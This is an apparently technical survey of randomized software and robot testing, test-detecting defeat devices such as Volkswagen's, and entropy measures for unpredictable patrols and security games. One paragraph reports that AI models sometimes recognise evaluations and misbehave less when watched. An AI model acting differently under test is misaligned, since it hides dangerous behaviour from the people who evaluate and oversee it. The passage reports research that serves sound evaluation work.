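Software engineers have long used fuzzing to test programs. A fuzzer automatically generates large numbers of inputs, some of them deliberately malformed, and monitors the program for crashes and other unexpected behaviour. A fuzzer that sent completely random bytes would seldom get past a program's first checks. Fremont and Seshia write that a fuzzer for a network service should instead follow the rules of the protocol, perhaps only most of the time, and still produce many different sequences of messages.

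Katis, Fedyukovich and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesis of Infinite-State Systems with Random Behavior*, generated fuzzers of this kind automatically from written specifications. Each fuzzer works out which values the specification allows next and picks one at random. The researchers tried the method on ten programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, an automated software security contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. For each program, they first worked out by hand which inputs it accepts. The resulting fuzzer mostly sent valid inputs. When its last test had reached no new part of the program, it sent an invalid input with probability 0.2.

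The comparison tools were AFL, a popular general-purpose fuzzer that alters existing inputs and keeps the ones that reach new code, and AFLFast, an extension of AFL. Each run lasted up to nine hours. The synthesized fuzzers crashed seven of the ten programs, including the three that AFL and AFLFast crashed. These figures count programs that crashed at least once, so they don't show how many separate vulnerabilities each tool found.

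Katis and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests executed. The synthesized fuzzers had the highest coverage on four programs and came within four percentage points of the best tool on four more. They trailed by 8 points on an email program and by 19 on the remaining program. The paper's text includes the email program among those within 4%, but its table gives 84.84% for the synthesized fuzzer and 92.90% for the best alternative.

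Higher coverage did not always mean more crashes. On a messaging program, the synthesized fuzzer covered 81% of the lines and AFL up to 84%, but only the synthesized fuzzer caused a crash. On a program for managing user accounts, the synthesized fuzzer covered 80% and AFL at most 67%, but neither caused a crash. A test can execute a faulty line without supplying the value that makes it fail, so variety in the input values matters as well as variety in the code they reach.

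This comparison is weak evidence about randomness itself, because AFL is also random and the synthesized fuzzers had a handwritten specification. Katis and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of randomness with a simulated robot that has to avoid a pursuer on a grid. They generated a random controller and a deterministic one from the same specification. The random one visited the whole grid in fewer than 250 turns, while the deterministic one had visited only 30% of it after 1,000. In a related simulation they skewed the random numbers, and the robot remained safe but kept to one part of the arena. These illustrative runs measured where the robot went and included no faults to find, but a test controller that stays in one area can't find faults elsewhere.

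### Random or directed tests

A directed tester uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one, while a random tester ignores them. For example, a directed tester might score each flight by how close the drone came to an obstacle, then make small changes to the flights that came closest. This works well if small changes to a near miss tend to produce a crash. If they don't, the scores can lead the search away from crashes, and computing the scores takes time that a random tester could use to run more tests.

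Several recent comparisons favour directed testing over random testing. *SafePlanner* (2026) tests the part of an automated driving system that plans the car's movements. Its directed method found ten bugs, while random inputs found four. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) looks for small disturbances that cause failures in three models used by a robot that refurbishes laptops. With directed search, 26.3%, 23.3% and 10.4% of the disturbances caused a failure in the three models, compared with 9.9%, 6.4% and 1.5% with random search. The disturbances that caused failures were also smaller with directed search.

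Directed methods don't always outperform random testing. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeated an earlier study in which a tester trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards, had beaten random testing. The replication did not confirm the result. The researchers then redesigned the tester to suit the problem better, and the new version beat random testing.

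In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) ran five directed fuzzers and a random tester under the same conditions. They criticize earlier studies for often leaving out random testing. They found that random testing did better than many of the directed methods, particularly on simple tasks, but that directed methods mattered more as the tasks became complex.

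The tasks suggest why. In the simplest, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the tests vary only its starting position, so random draws soon cover the range. The tested controller failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen starts, so a random tester would find a failure about once in 91 tries. In the most complex, a simulated car drives through a city, and 66 numbers describe each test, including the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. Random draws can't cover that many combinations, and a fault that requires particular values for several of the numbers at once may never appear unless something guides the search.

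The fuzzer that found the most crashes in the study found a limited range of them, while another, designed to explore, found more varied ones. When Kang and colleagues used the crashes to retrain the tested controllers, the methods that aimed for diversity improved robustness the most. Ten different crashes may therefore help an engineer repair a system more than a hundred versions of the same crash.

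*DreamTest* (2026) describes a directed search that got stuck. The method uses a learned model of the environment to predict which tests will fail, then checks up to 50 of them in a full simulator. It generally found more kinds of failure than the methods it was compared with. But when the tests were roads, one version of the search stayed close to its starting road and kept reproducing the same crash. Competing methods with less accurate predictions may have found more distinct failures because errors in their scores pushed the search elsewhere. The paper offers this only as a plausible explanation. If it is right, some randomness can help a directed search, just as it helps a tester with no guidance.

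Some testers now treat variety as a goal alongside severity. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) uses a drone-testing competition, first held in 2024, as its case study. Entrants place box-shaped obstacles in a 70-by-40-metre area, and a simulated drone must fly its mission around them. The organisers score each set of tests by how close the drone comes to the obstacles and how much the tests differ from one another, so an entrant can't win simply by submitting minor variations of one dangerous layout.

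A directed search that rewards crashes can also produce tests that no autopilot could pass. Li and colleagues argue that most methods for generating critical situations ignore what the car can physically do. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If a test puts a stationary obstacle 15 metres ahead and leaves no room to swerve, the car will hit it however good its autopilot is. Testing on open roads avoids impossible situations, but Li and colleagues point out that rare and complex ones seldom occur there. Many open-road tests are also too easy to be informative. A car that drives through a green light without needing to change speed may be driving well or may be ignoring the light.

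Kang and colleagues guard against impossible tests by giving each test to a second, independently trained controller and counting a crash only if that controller completes the task. The check is cautious because it also discards tests that are possible but too hard for both controllers.

Even with valid tests, the failure rate from a directed search doesn't estimate how often the system will fail in use, because the search seeks out failures. The laptop robot's 26.3% came from such a search. To estimate the rate in use, a tester has to draw situations as often as they occur there, which can conflict with the wish for variety. A fault that appears once in a million journeys barely affects the estimate, but a safety engineer will still want to see it. One set of tests is unlikely to serve both purposes well, and there is little evidence on how best to combine tests for the two, particularly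 for robots. Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026), in *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, reviewed 247 papers on robot testing and classed only eight as fuzzing.

### Tests that the system can recognise

Unlike the systems described so far, Volkswagen's diesel cars responded to signs that they were being tested. To certify a car in the United States, a laboratory drives it on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds, which the regulations list second by second. In a notice of violation dated 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said the company's software detected this test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During the test, the software kept emissions within the legal limit. On the road, it switched to different settings, and the car emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted level of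 nitrogen oxides. In January 2017, the US Department of Justice announced that Volkswagen had agreed to plead guilty, and said about 590,000 of the cars had been sold in the country.

The EPA's notice traces the discovery to researchers at West Virginia University, who had measured the emissions of two Volkswagen models on ordinary roads and published the results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update. The California Air Resources Board then tested the updated cars. In a letter to the company, it described a laboratory test that repeatedly ran one phase of the standard schedule, with emissions rising as the test went on. Both the road measurements and California's laboratory test worked because they departed from the one procedure that the software had been written to recognise, though neither relied on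 randomness.

Secrecy matters when a manufacturer can hide a fault from known tests. Suppose the new drone in the 100-behaviour example instead has a fault that appears in all 100 behaviours, but its maker knows which 20 the regulator will test and suppresses the fault in those. The regulator will never find the fault by testing the published list, however many times it repeats the tests. Testing one behaviour drawn secretly at random from all 100 reveals the fault with probability 0.8, and five independent draws all miss it only about three times in 10,000.

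The secret draw works only if the maker's software can't detect a test in some other way. On most test rollers, a car drives straight ahead without steering, so software that monitors the steering wheel could detect the test even if the laboratory chose a new speed schedule at random every morning. To defeat such software, the tests have to resemble normal use in every respect that the system can sense.

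Regulators have since changed their tests in both ways. A week after the notice, the EPA told carmakers that it might test any car under conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal use. Since 2017 the European Union has required new car models to pass a test on public roads, where the traffic is different each time. These tests are both harder to anticipate and closer to ordinary driving than the old ones, so later improvements in emissions can't show how much the unpredictability contributes.

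Some AI models can also distinguish a test from real use. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and the developer OpenAI reported on training intended to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The models broke fewer rules afterwards, but they sometimes recognised that they were being tested and were less likely to misbehave when they did, so the training may have achieved less than the results suggest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now make this distinction more often, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release. Neither publication provides evidence that randomizing the tests solves the problem. Varying the details of a test would help little if the model recognises something that all the tests share, such as an unrealistic scenario.

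## Entropy measures for patrol routes and schedules

A planner designing an unpredictable patrol must first decide what an observer should be unable to predict. A burglar watching one door needs to know when the guard will return, while someone trying to shoot down a drone needs to know its next move. Entropy can measure either kind of uncertainty, but a patrol that scores well on one measure may be easy to predict in another respect.

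### The best single guess

Suppose a drone flies a favourite route half the time and otherwise picks one of 2²⁰ (about a million) other routes with equal probability. The favourite has a surprise of 1 bit, and each of the others, with a probability of 2⁻²¹, has a surprise of 21 bits. The entropy of the route is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 21 = 11 bits, the same as for a drone that chooses evenly among 2,048 routes. An attacker who can lie in wait on only one route can meet the first drone on about half of days, but the second only about once in 2,048 days.

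Min-entropy captures this difference. It is minus the logarithm of the largest probability:

H_min = −log₂(max p)

The best single guess is right with probability 2 to the power −H_min. The drone with the favourite route has a min-entropy of 1 bit, and the drone with 2,048 equally likely routes has 11 bits. Min-entropy is never higher than Shannon entropy, and the two are equal only when all possible outcomes are equally likely.

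Shannon entropy is a suitable measure when an observer can narrow down the route with yes-or-no questions. If the drone flies its favourite route half the time, this observer would first ask whether it is on that route and, if not, halve the remaining routes 20 times, which takes 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 questions on average. An observer who can only name one route at a time needs about 262,000 guesses on average. That high average offers little reassurance if an attacker needs to succeed only once, because the first guess is still right half the time.

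Min-entropy can also mislead, because it depends only on the most likely outcome. A drone that chose between two routes by a fair coin would also have a min-entropy of 1 bit. An attacker with two guesses would be certain to find it, whereas a second guess hardly helps against the drone with a million spare routes. Neither measure accounts for how much damage an attack would do. In the two-target game, choosing by a fair coin gives the highest possible entropy of both kinds, but an informed attacker does more damage against a guard who chooses this way than against one who never moves.

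### Weighted policy entropy

A drone makes many choices on one flight, so a planner needs a measure for the whole policy. In 2006, Paruchuri and colleagues proposed weighted policy entropy, which adds up the entropy of the drone's choice in each state, weighted by how often the drone gets there. For flights that begin in one known state, it is

H_W = Σ over states s of x(s) · [−Σ over actions a of π(a | s) log π(a | s)]

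Here x(s) is the expected number of visits to state s on one flight, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in that state. If the drone chooses between two directions with equal probability, a junction it passes three times per flight contributes 3 bits, and a junction it reaches on one flight in ten contributes 0.1 bits. The measure suits an observer who knows the policy, can see the drone's current state and is trying to predict its next action.

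The planner sets a minimum expected reward, E_min, and looks for the policy with the highest weighted entropy that meets it. The variables are the visit counts from the ordinary linear program, one for each action in each state. These counts must balance, so that the drone acts in a state exactly as often as it starts or arrives there.

Paruchuri and colleagues wrote that weighted entropy is neither convex nor concave in the unknowns, which would leave a solver with no guarantee of finding the best answer in reasonable time. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Savas, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) corrected this by showing that the problem is a special case of a convex one. Averaging two sets of visit counts gives an entropy at least as high as the average of their entropies, so a solver cannot get stuck at a false peak. Standard methods can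 get as close to the optimum as the planner likes in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

### CRLP and BRLP

The 2006 paper presents two faster methods that use only linear programs. Both start from a very random reference policy, normally one that gives every action the same probability.

The simpler method, CRLP (convex combination for randomization), blends the reference policy with the best one:

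1. Solve the ordinary linear program for the highest expected reward, E*, and keep the visit counts x* that achieve it.
2. Work out the visit counts x̄ and the expected reward Ē of the reference policy.
3. Set β = (E* − E_min) / (E* − Ē).
4. Combine the counts as (1 − β)x* + βx̄, then divide each count by the total for its state to get the action probabilities.

If the best policy earns 100, the reference policy earns 40 and the floor is 70, then β is 0.5. The blend earns exactly 70 because expected reward is a weighted sum of the visit counts. On average, it visits each state as often as a drone that tosses a coin before each flight to choose between the two policies. The method's weakness is that the drone has to visit every state at least half as often as the reference policy does, even where there is nothing worth watching.

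BRLP (binary search for randomization) restricts only what the drone does in the states it reaches. Each action there must have at least β times its probability under the reference policy. With four actions and β = 0.4, every action has a probability of at least 0.1, and the best one can have up to 0.7. The method searches for the right β:

1. Start with β = 0.5, halfway between the limits 0 and 1.
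2. Solve a linear program for the highest reward any policy can earn while respecting these minimum probabilities.
3. If the reward is above the floor, make the current β the new lower limit. Otherwise make it the new upper limit.
4. Move β halfway between the limits and solve again, until the reward is within a chosen tolerance of the floor.

In one example with β = 0.4, CRLP's blend earned a reward of 26.29 with an entropy of 5.44, while BRLP's constraint earned 25.57 with an entropy of 6.82. Interpolating between the published figures gives CRLP an entropy of only about 6 at a reward of 25.57. BRLP also lets the planner set the reference probabilities to zero in states that no adversary can attack, so the drone can behave predictably where that does no harm. CRLP cannot do this because its reference has to be a complete policy.

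Paruchuri and colleagues compared the methods on ten simulated MDPs with 28 to 40 states. Each state was a region for a drone to watch, and the researchers drew the rewards and transition probabilities at random. The highest achievable entropy averaged 8.89. Direct maximization and BRLP both reached it when the drone had to earn only about 50% of the maximum reward. If the drone had to earn the maximum reward, its policy was deterministic.

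Across the range of floors, BRLP ran seven times faster than direct maximization and produced about 10% less entropy. CRLP was four times faster than BRLP, but its entropy was about 18% lower than BRLP's and never reached the maximum. BRLP's speed advantage may depend partly on the solver. When Savas and colleagues ran BRLP and direct maximization on a larger problem, built from an MDP with 200 states, direct maximization took at most 155 seconds and BRLP at most 92.

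The 2006 experiments also counted how many probes an observer would need to identify the drone's actions. In each probe, the observer checks whether the drone is taking one particular action, starting with the most likely. At an entropy of 8, the observer needed about 9 probes. The ratio is the same for four equally likely actions, which have 2 bits of entropy. The observer needs one probe to identify the first action, two for the second and three for either of the last two, an average of 2.25. An observer working from a slightly wrong copy of the policy needed at least as many probes as one with the correct copy. Since the probe counts and the entropy come from the same probabilities, the experiment confirms that entropy makes actions harder to identify, but it doesn't measure how much harm an attacker could do.

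Weighted policy entropy can mislead because it counts every action, whether or not the choice matters to an observer. Suppose the drone can fly to the next house at a height of 50 or 60 metres. Choosing the height by a coin toss adds one bit of entropy at every step, but a thief waiting at the next house can still predict when the drone will arrive.

### Drones that have to coordinate

Randomness reduces performance more when several drones depend on one another. For example, Paruchuri and colleagues describe two drones clearing a road for a food convoy. A landmine is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Each drone can sense, shoot left or shoot right, but the two cannot communicate. They destroy the mine only if they shoot at the correct side together, and they damage the road if they shoot at different sides.

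The researchers' method for teams starts with a good deterministic plan for the pair of drones. It holds one drone's plan fixed and uses BRLP to randomize the other's, giving up part of the reward, then swaps the drones' roles. In a two-step version of the task with a floor of 50% of the best reward, giving up all the reward the floor allows in a single round randomizes only one drone and yields an entropy of 1.53. Two rounds raise the entropy to 2.52, and eight rounds to only 2.66.

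On a three-step version, the pair reached an entropy of 3.62 when it had to keep at least half the reward, but only 1.06 when it had to keep 90%. Even at half the reward, the pair fell short of maximum entropy, which a single drone had reached under the same limit. Part of the gap comes from the penalty for a mismatch. In one case, where the pair had to keep 70% of the reward, dividing the penalty by 12 raised the entropy from 1.87 to 2.53.

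Communication would remove much of the difficulty. If both drones can see the whole situation and share a source of random numbers, a planner can treat them as one agent and use the single-drone methods. The shared numbers must then stay secret, like a guard's nightly draw.

### The entropy of a whole path

Savas and colleagues measure the entropy of the path, the full sequence of states the drone passes through:

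H = −Σ over paths of P(path) log P(path)

When the entropy of a drone's path through its states is finite, it equals the sum, over all states, of the expected number of visits to each state times the entropy of the next state. The formula resembles weighted policy entropy, but it measures randomness in where the drone goes, not in which action it takes. If the states record only which house the drone is at, choosing its height by coin toss adds no entropy, but random gusts that send it to a different house do, even if the controller is deterministic.

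Making the choice at each junction as random as possible can leave the whole route more predictable than it needs to be. Suppose a drone comes to a junction where the left road leads straight to its target and the right road leads to a second junction, with two more roads to choose from. Tossing a fair coin at both junctions gives the three routes probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and an entropy of 1.5 bits. The maximum is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, which the drone reaches by turning right at the first junction two times in three. Each route then has a probability of 1/3, so an attacker's best guess is correct a third of the time instead of half.

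The drone's task is given as a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about the order of events. A typical formula requires the drone never to enter a red zone, and eventually to reach its target and stay there. Software turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks how much of the task the drone has completed, and combines it with the map. The drone completes the task by reaching certain states of the combined model. A convex program can find the policy with the highest path entropy among those that reach these states with the required probability.

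That highest value doesn't always exist, and Savas and colleagues distinguish three cases, here for memoryless policies:

- The maximum is finite if every place where the drone could stay forever leaves it only one next state at each step and no way out. A drone that has to land at its target and stay there is an example.
- The maximum is infinite if some policy can keep the next state uncertain forever, as when a guard moves between two posts by tossing a coin at every step.
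- The maximum is unbounded if every policy has finite entropy but some other policy always has more.

Suppose a hovering drone leaves with probability δ at each step and otherwise stays where it is. It makes 1/δ choices on average, so its path entropy is the entropy of one choice divided by δ. This is 2 bits for δ = 0.5, 4.69 bits for δ = 0.1 and 8.08 bits for δ = 0.01. The entropy grows without bound as δ approaches 0, but at δ = 0 it is zero because the drone never leaves.

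With δ = 0.01, the hovering drone has far more path entropy than a delivery drone that picks one of 24 orders at random, which has 4.58 bits. Yet an observer who predicts that the hovering drone will stay put for the next step is right 99% of the time. Lingering raises path entropy because each extra step is another chance for the drone to do something unexpected.

Savas and colleagues deal with this by capping the drone's expected travel time. In one simulated grid, the fastest policy needs about 14 steps. With the cap at 14, the drone uses only the shortest paths, while a cap of 60 lets it cover much more of the grid. In another grid, they kept the cap at 33 steps and lengthened the list of places the drone had to visit in order. As the list grew, both the entropy and the number of probes an observer needed fell. The longest list took at least 33 steps, which left little room for variation.

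They also compared their path-entropy method with the two 2006 methods on the MDP with 200 states, where the drone had to reach a target and avoid unsafe states. With a required success rate of 50%, predicting the drone's path took about twice as many probes under their method as under BRLP. Direct maximization of weighted entropy also did worse than path entropy. The observer in this test had to name the next state, so chance in the environment counted towards the score, and only the path-entropy method takes advantage of it. The test is fair if the attacker knows no more about the weather than the drone does, but an attacker with a better forecast would need fewer probes. Causal entropy avoids this dependence by counting only the agent's own choices.

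### Patrols that never end

Many patrols have no final state, because the guard has to keep visiting the same sites. The path entropy of such a patrol is infinite whether the guard jumps at random at every step or follows a fixed cycle and makes a random jump one time in a hundred. Chen, Li and Yin (2022), in *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, therefore use the entropy rate, the average entropy per step in the long run:

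rate = lim (1/k) H(X₁, …, X_k) = Σ over states s of π(s) L(s)

Here X₁ to X_k are the first k states, π(s) is the long-run share of time spent in state s, and L(s) is the entropy of the next state after s. In the four-site patrol, the rate is zero for the fixed cycle and 2 bits per step for uniform random jumps. For the guard who makes a random jump one time in a hundred, it is about 0.08 bits per step.

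Chen and colleagues object that maximizing total entropy on an endless task essentially produces a patrol that is random at first and predictable afterwards, because the total stays finite only if later behaviour is deterministic. Their method finds the highest entropy rate among policies that complete the task with probability one, also in polynomial time.

The entropy rate is a long-run average, so no finite period affects it. A guard who walks a fixed route for the first month and then jumps at random has the same rate as one who jumps at random from the start, even though a burglar would find the first guard much easier to predict during that month.

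The entropy rate also averages over places. Suppose a guard alternates between a control room and one of 64 storerooms, chosen uniformly each time. The guard makes a 6-bit choice at every second step, so the rate is 3 bits per step, higher than for random jumps among four sites. But the guard is in the control room at every second step, so a thief who needs one step there only has to wait for the guard to leave.

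A different entropy is calculated from the probability distribution of the patrol's position at one moment. The 2026 work by Akshay and colleagues on entropy objectives studies such distributions in general systems, not specifically in patrols. For a patrol, position entropy suits an observer who has not yet seen the guard. If a guard starts the four-site cycle at a random site, the position entropy is 2 bits at every moment, just as for random jumps. But after one sighting, an observer who knows the cycle can work out the guard's position for the rest of the night.

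### The time until the guard returns

An intruder who hides near one site cares mainly about how long the guard will be away. Duan, George and Bullo (2018), in *Markov Chains with Maximum Return Time Entropy for Robotic Surveillance*, measure how uncertain that is. They consider patrols in which the probabilities for the next site depend only on the current one. Return-time entropy is

J = Σ over sites i of π_i H(T_i)

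where T_i is the time between leaving site i and getting back to it, and π_i is the share of visits that go to site i. On the four-site cycle the guard always returns after four steps, so J is 0 bits. With uniform random jumps, the guard returns at each step with probability 1/4, and J is 3.25 bits. Duan and colleagues prove that no patrol with the same visit frequencies can have a higher value if every move takes one step. For a given average return time, the most uncertain pattern is the one in which the chance of a return is the same at every step, however long the guard has been away.

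When all moves take one step, return-time entropy is at least the entropy rate and at most the entropy rate times the number of sites. For the random jumps, the range is 2 to 8 bits. This range is wide enough that maximizing one measure may not maximize the other. Duan and colleagues show this on a ring of eight sites where the guard has to visit alternate sites twice as often as the sites between them. They computed three patrols, and the figures below are their results converted from nats to bits.

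| Patrol on the ring | Return-time entropy (bits) | Entropy rate (bits per step) | Average steps to reach a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest return-time entropy | 3.60 | 1.25 | 10.0 |
| Highest entropy rate | 3.39 | 1.43 | 19.5 |
| Fastest coverage | 2.83 | 0.67 | 6.2 |

The last column averages over destinations, giving busier sites more weight. The patrol with the highest entropy rate takes nearly twice as long to reach a typical site as the patrol with the highest return-time entropy. The first patrol wanders back and forth, while the second tends to keep moving around the ring in one direction.

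Except in simple cases, no formula gives J directly, so Duan and colleagues calculate the return-time probabilities step by step. To return to a site in exactly k steps, the guard must first move to another site, then reach the original one for the first time k − 1 steps later. The probabilities for k steps therefore follow from those for k − 1. The method also works when moves take different lengths of time.

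A guard could stay away for any length of time, so the calculation needs a cutoff. The researchers choose one that guarantees the ignored returns have a total probability of at most a chosen η. For the four-site jumps and η = 0.1, the cutoff is 39 steps. The guarantee is very cautious, because the actual chance of an absence longer than that is about one in 75,000.

The program then adjusts the patrol's probabilities in small steps in the direction that raises J. After each step, it corrects them to fit the map and the required visit frequencies. Starting from different patrols led to slightly different answers, so this method, unlike the path-entropy program, may stop at a patrol that is good but not the best.

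### A test against a rational intruder

To find out whether return-time entropy helps to catch anyone, Duan and colleagues simulated an intruder who has learned the distribution of return times at one site. The intruder sees the guard leave, then picks the waiting time after which an attack has the lowest chance of detection. If the guard has been away for s steps and the attack takes τ steps, that chance is

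P(T ≤ s + τ | T > s)

The intruder has limited patience and doesn't plan on absences that occur less than about 10% of the time.

On a 4-by-4 grid, the patrol with the highest return-time entropy caught the most intruders when attacks were short or of moderate length. The patrol with the highest entropy rate came second, and the fastest patrol did badly against short attacks. On a map of 12 crime locations in San Francisco, the patrol with the highest return-time entropy beat the fastest one only when attacks were fairly short. Its return-time entropy was 7.22 bits, compared with 3.56 for the fastest patrol, but it took 2.6 times as long on average to reach a location.

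In the four-site patrol, the better strategy depends on how long the attack takes. Random jumps do better than the cycle against a three-step attack that begins as the guard leaves. If the attack takes four steps, the cycle always catches the intruder, while random jumps succeed with probability 0.684. In that case, a patrol with zero entropy is optimal. A planner therefore needs to estimate how long an attack takes before choosing the patrol with the higher entropy.

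The simulated intruder also picks a site at random, in proportion to how often the guard visits it. This suits a measure that averages over sites, but a real intruder may look for the easiest one. The guard who alternates between the control room and 64 storerooms has a return-time entropy of 3.72 bits, above the 3.25 of the four-site jumps, but all of it comes from the storerooms. Duan and colleagues present the highest-entropy patrol as a rule of thumb and leave open how to design the best patrol against their intruder.

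### What one sighting reveals about other places

An observer at one site may also learn about the others. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which two rangers protect four cells of a conservation area in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon. The planner calculates how often each cell needs a ranger at each time, then chooses randomly among three daily schedules, with probabilities that produce those frequencies.

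A poacher who looks at the top-left cell in the morning can always find an unguarded cell in the afternoon. If a ranger is there, the rangers are following the third schedule, which leaves two known cells empty in the afternoon. If nobody is there, the rangers are following one of the other two schedules, and both leave the bottom-left cell empty in the afternoon. The poacher doesn't need to know how often the rangers use each schedule, only which cells each one covers in the morning and afternoon.

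Xu and colleagues prove that some leak of this kind is unavoidable if the defender always uses every patroller. Let X_i be 1 if somebody is guarding place i and 0 otherwise. If the attacker watches a place k that is guarded only some of the time, then

E[Σ over i ≠ k of H(X_i | X_k)] < Σ over i ≠ k of H(X_i)

Observing place k reduces, on average, the attacker's total uncertainty about the other places. For any single place, the uncertainty cannot rise on average, so E[H(X_i | X_k)] ≤ H(X_i). The paper reverses the inequality in this intermediate step, but its final result has the right direction.

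Suppose one guard is equally likely to be at any of four sites. An attacker who has seen nothing has 0.811 bits of uncertainty about each site, which sum to 2.43 bits over the first three. If the attacker looks at the fourth site and the guard is there, the other three are empty and no uncertainty remains. If the guard is not there, each of the other three has the guard with probability 1/3, and their total uncertainty rises to 2.75 bits. The guard is away from the fourth site three times in four, so looking there reduces the total uncertainty about the other three from 2.43 to 2.07 bits on average.

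The planner can still choose how much a sighting reveals. A drone is just as likely to turn left at a given junction whether one coin toss each morning sets all its turns or each turn has its own toss, but seeing one turn reveals all the day's other turns in the first case and none of them in the second.

Xu and colleagues propose a similar remedy for patrol schedules. The planner works out how often to guard each place, assuming that nothing leaks. It then uses the mixture of schedules with the highest Shannon entropy among all those that guard each place that often. This mixture protects as well as any of the others against an attacker who sees no leaked information. Ordinary software for these games instead looks for a mixture of only a few schedules, to save computing time.

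Xu and colleagues show that finding the highest-entropy mixture is equivalent to computing a weighted count of all possible schedules, and that the problem is #P-hard even with only two time periods. #P-hard problems are among the hardest counting problems, and nobody knows a fast method for solving them. But if the number of patrollers is small and fixed, a program can do the count quickly by working forward in time. For two patrollers, the program records a total for each pair of cells they could occupy in the current period, and calculates that total from the totals for the pairs they could have occupied in the previous period.

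A fast method also exists for air marshals who fly out on one international flight and back on another. For other cases, the paper offers a quicker approximation called CARD, which splits the required coverage into a different small, random set of schedules each time it runs.

The alternative to maximizing entropy is to model exactly what the attacker can see and plan against that. Xu and colleagues compared the approaches on random games with 20 targets and six patrollers. The exact method did better when the defender knew which target was leaking. Maximum entropy did better when the defender had only a rough idea of which target was leaking, or when the attacker had tricked the defender into believing in a false leak. The exact method could handle only 25 to 30 targets, while the maximum-entropy methods handled 300 within two minutes.

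In a second set of simulations, two patrollers moved among nine cells over nine time steps. Against the maximum-entropy schedule, even an attacker who saw six of the nine cells at the first step gained little more than one with no information. Against the ordinary schedule, the gain grew with the number of cells the attacker could see. In simulations with 100 flights, the ordinary method used 53 different schedules on average. The maximum-entropy method drew 100,000 schedules, of which 99,997 were different.

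A schedule can have high entropy overall and still contain a damaging link between two places. A schedule built from 20 independent coin tosses has 20 bits of entropy, even if one toss decides both whether a ranger guards the main gate in the morning and whether the waterhole is unguarded in the afternoon. A planner who knows which pair of places matters can measure the link by calculating the entropy of the afternoon position given the morning sighting.

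The simulations with moving patrollers were also favourable to the method, because the attacker observed only the first step and struck at the last. Xu and colleagues found that the link between a patroller's early and late positions weakens over time, and that the attacker gains less from the observation as the number of steps grows. A poacher who checks for rangers at noon and strikes soon afterwards would learn more, since a ranger on foot could not have gone far.

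## Causal entropy: randomness in choices made before the outcome is known

A drone's route depends partly on its controller and partly on luck, such as a gust that pushes it into the next street. Causal entropy counts only the controller's part. It measures how uncertain each choice is to someone who knows what has happened so far but not what will happen next.

### Conditioning on what has been revealed

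Suppose the controller sees a state S₁, takes an action A₁, sees the next state S₂, takes A₂, and so on for T steps. The probability of the actions, causally conditioned on the states, is a product with one factor per step:

P(A₁…A_T ‖ S₁…S_T) = Π over t of P(A_t | A₁…A_{t−1}, S₁…S_t)

The double bar marks causal conditioning, which means that each factor depends only on the earlier actions and the states up to the moment of choice. These factors are the controller's policy. For a memoryless policy, each factor is the probability of the action given the current state.

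Causal entropy is the expected negative logarithm of this product:

H(A ‖ S) = E[−log P(A₁…A_T ‖ S₁…S_T)]

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so causal entropy splits into steps:

H(A ‖ S) = Σ over t of H(A_t | A₁…A_{t−1}, S₁…S_t)

Each term is a conditional entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about one thing once another is known. The terms condition on earlier actions, so the drone that tosses one coin in the morning to decide all four turns has a causal entropy of only 1 bit, all from the first turn.

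Ordinary conditional entropy, H(A | S), is the same sum over steps, except that every term conditions on all the states, S₁ to S_T. Extra information cannot raise uncertainty on average, so each term is no larger than the matching term in causal entropy. Causal entropy is therefore at least as large as ordinary conditional entropy.

### One choice and a gust of wind

The two measures can differ greatly even for a single decision. Suppose a drone chooses left or right by flipping a fair coin, and its next position matches the choice with probability 0.9. The rest of the time, the wind carries it to the other side.

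The causal entropy is 1 bit, because nothing known before the choice makes either side more likely. If someone later reads the position log and finds the drone on the left, there is a 0.9 probability that it chose left. The remaining uncertainty is then 0.469 bits, the same as for a 90/10 coin.

| Chance that the position matches the choice | Causal entropy (bits) | Entropy given the whole state record (bits) | Difference (bits) |
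|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A drone with perfect steering is completely predictable by the ordinary measure, while one whose steering has no effect is as random as possible. That would be sensible for an investigator reconstructing the drone's choices from its log, but an attacker who has to act before the drone moves can't use its next position.

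In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) brought causal entropy into the study of decisions because earlier methods conditioned an agent's actions on the full sequence of states, as if the agent had known it from the start. When chance affects what happens, the agent learns each state only after taking the actions that lead to it.

### Directed information

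Causal entropy comes from communication theory, where engineers had met the same problem in channels with feedback. The sender on such a channel learns what the receiver got and adjusts the next symbol. Each side's signals then depend on the other's, just as a drone's actions and position depend on each other. Mutual information, the usual measure of shared information, is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is the same in both directions, so it can't separate the two influences.

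Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace the idea to Hans Marko's work of the 1960s and 1970s on two-way communication, which he applied to a pair of monkeys to work out how strongly each influenced the other. James Massey gave directed information its present form in 1990:

I(X → Y) = Σ over t of I(X₁…X_t ; Y_t | Y₁…Y_{t−1})

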